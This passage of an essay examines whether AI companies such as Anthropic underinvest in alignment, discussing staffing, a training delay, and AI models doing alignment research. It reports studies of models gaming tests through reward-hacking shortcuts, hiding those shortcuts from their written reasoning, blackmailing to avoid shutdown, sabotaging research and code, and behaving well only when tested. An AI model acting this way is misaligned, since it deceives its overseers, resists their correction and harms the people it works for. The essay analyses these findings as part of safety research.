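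Companies are partly responsible for any shortage of safety staff. Anthropic is moving existing employees, mostly people who built models, to safety work. Some may take months to become useful in alignment research, though security and monitoring are probably closer to their previous work.

Someone also has to check the work that AI agents do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote, and human attention had become the bottleneck. This suggests that paying for more agents would not produce a proportional increase in checked results, although the study covers the whole company and is only indirect evidence about safety research.

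Ideas may be the scarcest resource. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that he considers the risk from current models low. An employee has little reason to invent such an admission weeks before his company sells shares. But the company may lack a plan because it has spent too little on finding one for years.

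Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, puts more weight on time. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, probably under an agreement with China. Amodei is more hopeful and says stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable.

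*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Amodei's view as a belief in "operational excellence" combined with moderate caution. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". In Nelson's comparison, alignment is like the Moon landing if Amodei is right, and a rich and careful organisation can finish the job, but it is closer to the schools if Lifland is right, and money and care may not be enough.

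### Six weeks, or two to three days

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text and other data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The delay was separate from the pause on general release.

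Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. But in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Both descriptions can be right, because a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that hardly changes when the technology arrives. Anthropic's researchers are still working, and they can presumably use what they learn before January in the postponed run. Its rivals are also free to continue.

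Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Lifland estimates that this would matter more if the company kept it up as AI took over more of its own development, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The effects build up because the wait applies to each such model, while the six-week delay happens only once. These figures come from a model of unprecedented events, so they are better for comparing the two measures than for predicting dates.

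The staff moves may add more to safety research than the delay does. If 500 people worked on safety across the industry, three extra days would add about four person-years of work, while moving 100 people for a year would add 100. The 500 is an invented figure, but the two would be equal only if about 12,000 people worked on safety. This comparison treats all work as interchangeable, which is wrong if the field mainly needs a few good ideas and years to test them.

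It is uncertain how much the delay hurt Anthropic. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a sham. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. That is a real sacrifice for a company that uses its models to write software, though Amodei did not say how large it was.

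### Requests that management refused

The share of its budget that a company spends on safety doesn't show whether it is unwilling or unable to do more. Two companies could each spend 5%. At one, researchers have forty promising projects but no chips to run them, so the company is unwilling to do more. The other already funds every promising project and may be unable to do more, because extra money would mostly pay for weak ones.

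Records of what safety researchers asked for and what management refused would help to distinguish the two cases. Fortune's report on the Superalignment team is valuable because it describes such refusals. Outside evaluators might be able to collect this evidence more systematically. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given several organisations, including the AI testing group METR, employee-like access to its models. Evaluators would also need to see the company's decisions about chips and staff.

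A high share can mislead too, since a company can reach it by relabelling security and customer support as safety. A company that honestly spent a third of its budget on safety would show that it was willing to work on the problem, but it might still fail. Results after a large increase in spending would be more informative. If Anthropic's security improves quickly once the new staff arrive but its alignment research does not, a lack of people was probably the main constraint on security but not on alignment. Amodei plans to judge the progress in January, but an independent evaluator's judgement would be more credible because he runs the company.

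A shortage of researchers would also become a weaker excuse if AI models could do alignment research, because a company could then do more of it by using more chips, without hiring anyone.

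## Using strong AI models to do alignment research

By late 2026, AI models were producing research that would have made a person famous, which gave critics a newer form of the capability argument. They argue that a company whose models can prove great theorems and plan experiments could surely set them to work on alignment, so if alignment is still unsolved, the company must prefer to use its models for something else.

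The best-known example of this skill came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found jointly with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the approach until, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

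Pure mathematics is very different from alignment, where researchers mostly run experiments on AI models. But there is also good evidence that models can plan experiments.

### Choosing experiments better than experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well a model decides which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the result. It uses eight new problems typical of AI development, such as choosing training data, modelling human preferences and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test acts as the researcher and only describes experiments in words. A second model, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports back, so the tested model can't score well just by being a good programmer.

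Each run allows 40 hours of chip time. After every attempt, the researcher sees a score on one dataset, but the final result depends on another that it never sees. Jaffe and Sherburn also paid 24 human experts to work on the problems with the same coding model and time limits, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

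Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the experts' efficiency. At that rate, it would take about 17 hours to reach a score that took an expert 40 hours. It also cost far less, averaging $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for a human expert with the same tools.

The result is impressive but less precise than it sounds. The test had only eight problems, and Opus 5.5 refused to do one of them, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. Each problem had about three experts, so the model beat the best of roughly three people, not the best of 24. The measure also gives more weight to speed than to quality. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, but the quality of their final results, compared with the experts', has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

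Jaffe and Sherburn also noticed that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

None of the 540 model submissions examined for TasteVal contained a component new to the scientific literature, and neither did another 1,600 or so experiments from the best runs. But none of the experts' submissions did either, so this is no evidence that the models are less inventive than people. It does mean that we can't use TasteVal to learn whether models would have the new ideas that alignment may need.

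At Google, at least, AI models' skill at choosing experiments had not yet transformed research. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although models were automating some parts of it.

### Answers that a machine can check

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that Lean's users certified the proof as correct the next day. People only had to confirm that the theorem at the end, which takes a few lines to state, was the Riemann hypothesis. They didn't have to read the whole proof or trust Claude.

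A checker like this makes an unreliable AI researcher useful. If a model produces 999 wrong proofs and one right one, the checker rejects the 999, and the company loses only some computing time. The company can also train the model to improve it, by rewarding every proof that passes. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links AI's fastest advances to this kind of check, such as automated tests for computer programs and symbolic verification for mathematics.

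Alignment has no such checker. A checker would have to show that a model will behave well in situations nobody has tried, including some in which the model could behave badly without being caught. Nobody can define "behaves well" in a few lines of Lean, and researchers can't yet prove much about how a large network will act. They can test examples, but that isn't proof. Before 2026, mathematicians had confirmed the Riemann hypothesis by computer for trillions of cases without finding an exception, and the hypothesis was still considered unproven.

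Examples can at least limit how common failures are. Suppose a model behaves well in all n of n tests, and the tests are a random sample of the situations it will meet. The highest failure rate q that is still plausible (at 95% confidence) satisfies

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives q ≈ 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be 0.03%. If people send the model 100 million requests a day, that would be 30,000 failures a day. And if the model goes on to meet situations unlike the tests, as it will if its abilities or its work change, the formula gives no limit at all.

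Several results suggest that models' advantage over experts shrinks when they lack a good way to check their work. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of their problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. An older model's efficiency fell by a similar proportion. Four problems are too few to be confident about the drop, and the experts never attempted the problems with the scoring method hidden, so they might have done worse too.

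Anthropic's similarly named test, TASTE, is closer to alignment. It consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 chose correctly 60% of the time, while researchers would agree with the answers an estimated 77% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, give or take about five points, so Fable 5 was only slightly better than chance. However, the researchers' judgement is itself an unreliable standard, because their ratings before they discussed the proposals barely predicted what other researchers thought.

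In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

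In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. If they are right, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence about alignment for much the same reason that success at ad targeting is weak evidence about fraud detection. In both cases, the system gets fast, reliable feedback on the first task but not on the second.

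Some alignment work has checkable answers. One of TasteVal's problems was about making a model resist hostile prompts, and a company can measure whether a new training method makes a model cheat less on a fixed set of tasks. The capability argument is fairly strong for problems like these, and a company that doesn't use its models to work on them is choosing not to.

### When training rewards the test

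Alignment is difficult partly because it lacks a checker, and partly because training pushes a model towards whatever weaknesses its tests have. The second problem makes alignment adversarial even if nobody attacks the model. Jailbreaking a finished model is a separate problem. Training adjusts a model to do better on its tests millions of times, and Li cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

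Suppose a model is learning to write programs, and automated tests mark its work. In 5% of its attempts the model takes a shortcut, such as recognising the tests and returning the expected answers without solving the problem. Shortcuts pass 90% of the time, while honest attempts pass 30% of the time. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it passes, and the model learns nothing else, the results look like this:

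| Rounds of training | Shortcuts | Attempts that pass | Attempts that solve the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 33% | 29% |
| 2 | 32% | 49% | 20% |
| 4 | 81% | 79% | 6% |

The model solves about a fifth as many problems as before, even though its pass rate more than doubled. This misleading result did not require the model to intend any deception, because training reinforced whatever had earned a reward.

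A developer has advantages over this opponent that Meta lacks against scammers. It controls the model's training, can copy the model and test it as often as it likes, and can inspect its internal activity. It also knows when the opponent will adapt, since the model's weights change only when someone trains it. However, if the developer finds a fault and adds a test for it, the next round of training may produce a model that passes the test but still has the fault. A capable model may even learn to tell tests from real use and behave well only in the tests.

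### The shortcuts that went unmentioned

Modern models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google was penalising a model for shortcuts and, in one training run, mistakenly applied the penalty to the written reasoning as well. Open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

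*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and was not part of any model Google released. During it, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If that means 126 shortcuts for every 100 at the start, the number the model took without mentioning them rose from 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. To a developer who counted suspicious words, the problem would have appeared to shrink by more than half while it was actually growing.

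In a comparable run without the mistake, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. It may not have caused the extra shortcuts, which could just reflect the model getting better at earning rewards. Nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts were still visible in the written reasoning at the end, so the reasoning remained a useful check, though a weaker one. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

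Written reasoning may become less informative even if every company follows that rule. Jack Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, now puts more of its effort into detecting bad behaviour from a model's internal activity, partly because it worries that reading the model's words will stop being enough.

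### Does good behaviour carry over?

No developer can train a model on every situation it will meet, so alignment depends on whether good behaviour learned in some situations carries over to others. Anthropic's researchers have found evidence both that it does and that it does not.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wrote *Teaching Claude Why* after some Claude models, in fictional tests, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The team tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4, whose original training text was collected before Anthropic published the blackmail test and so could not have included it. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across the three tests. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

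| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped only a little unless they also included good reasons. The last row is the most encouraging because the model applied what it had learned from cases of a person asking for advice to the very different case of an AI deciding whether to commit blackmail. It learned this from about a twenty-eighth as much text as in the row above.

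Kutasov and colleagues then ran a broader audit that did not resemble the training. The model trained on advice did best. Training on dilemmas like the tests had improved the test scores but not the audit results. Such training is dangerous because it can hide a problem without fixing it. Anthropic had already trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on similar dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models did.

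In other experiments, they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits lasted through the later training stage in which the model learns from rewards.

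Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Kutasov and colleagues selected the methods that worked after trying many that didn't, and they say they don't fully understand why those methods worked. They also found signs that alignment training can carry over narrowly. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, and even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe. So some alignment training carries over well, but nobody can reliably predict which.

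Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both the same alignment training. The two models learned different values, and a developer who saw only the shared alignment examples could not have told which values each had learned.

Researchers also keep finding new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes cases of leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These came a year after the blackmail tests, and a list of known problems can't rule out surprises like them.

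### Partial checks, cheap experiments and AI reviewers

Optimists can reply that people trust bridges and medicines without a mathematical proof. Many imperfect checks may be enough, especially if AI models can run experiments cheaply and review one another's work. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) is part of a series of essays that gives automated alignment research a central role in solving the problem.

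The advice experiment supports them, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the dilemmas and the advice, then rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that last rewrite, misbehaviour after training was 19% instead of 1%. So a model that misbehaved in about a fifth of the tests produced the training material that nearly eliminated its misbehaviour. People still designed the process and judged the results, but an AI evidently doesn't have to be perfectly aligned to do useful alignment research.

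Cheap experiments would also help a lot. At TasteVal's prices, $1 million pays for about 3,500 runs by Opus 5.5 or 110 by human experts. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many variants of their training data was one of the most important parts of their work, and models could do this faster.

Trying more variants also produces more false successes. Suppose an AI researcher invents 1,000 training methods, each producing a model that misbehaves 5% of the time, and tests each model on 200 situations. The average model will fail ten times, but the luckiest will probably fail only once or twice, so its failure rate will appear to be 1% or less. Retesting that model on new situations would expose the mistake. But if the new situations come from the same source as the old ones, they will miss the same problems.

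Copies of an AI model can also miss the same flaws when they review alignment research. If a reviewer misses 20% of flaws, three reviewers whose mistakes are independent would all miss the same flaw only 0.8% of the time. But if half of the missed flaws are ones that every copy of the model overlooks, three copies together would still miss about 10% of all flaws. KataGo had this problem when it learned Go by playing against itself, because its opponent shared its weaknesses. Epoch also found that models preferred their own work to better work by people, which would make them less reliable reviewers. Models from different companies would probably share fewer blind spots, though they learn from much of the same text.

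Companies could test AI reviewers on problems with known answers, for example by training a hidden flaw into a model and asking a reviewer to find it. If reviewers found nearly all of these flaws and rarely reported flaws in sound models, the optimists would have a much stronger case. It would be stronger still if outsiders chose the flaws and kept them secret, because people who build both the flaws and the reviewer may unconsciously fit one to the other. Even then, a flaw that survived training because it escaped every test might be harder to find than a planted one.

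Correct predictions would be more convincing. Before each experiment, the AI model doing the research would predict how a change in training will affect the tested model's behaviour in a situation left out of training. Jaffe and Sherburn already ask models to predict the scores of ordinary experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If models could predict alignment results at least as well, and stayed accurate as the situations became stranger and the tested models more capable, a company would have good reason to trust their predictions in situations it could not check. Lindsey's assessment suggests that researchers have not reached that point yet.

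Success with today's models would not show that the method will work with future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. People can usually recognise a bad answer from a current model. They may not recognise a subtle flaw in a safety argument written by a model that understands the subject better than they do, in which case the optimists' method depends on AI reviewers where people are least able to check them.

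Automation may also shorten the time available for alignment research. The skill that TasteVal measures speeds up research on more capable AI at least as much as research on alignment, because models do best on tasks with clear scores, and capability research has more of those. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the median date for superintelligent AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that progress on eight small problems matches progress at the frontier. But if it is even roughly right, a company can't count on faster alignment research to catch up unless it also gives that research a larger share of its models' time.

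A company could show outsiders that it was using its models for alignment research by publishing how much of their research time goes to alignment, along with goals for the results. In November Cheng pointed out that Anthropic's public roadmap of high-priority safety goals contained none for alignment. This may be because alignment was a low priority, though Anthropic had moved staff to it by the end of the month. It may also be because it is hard to write an alignment goal that anyone could check.
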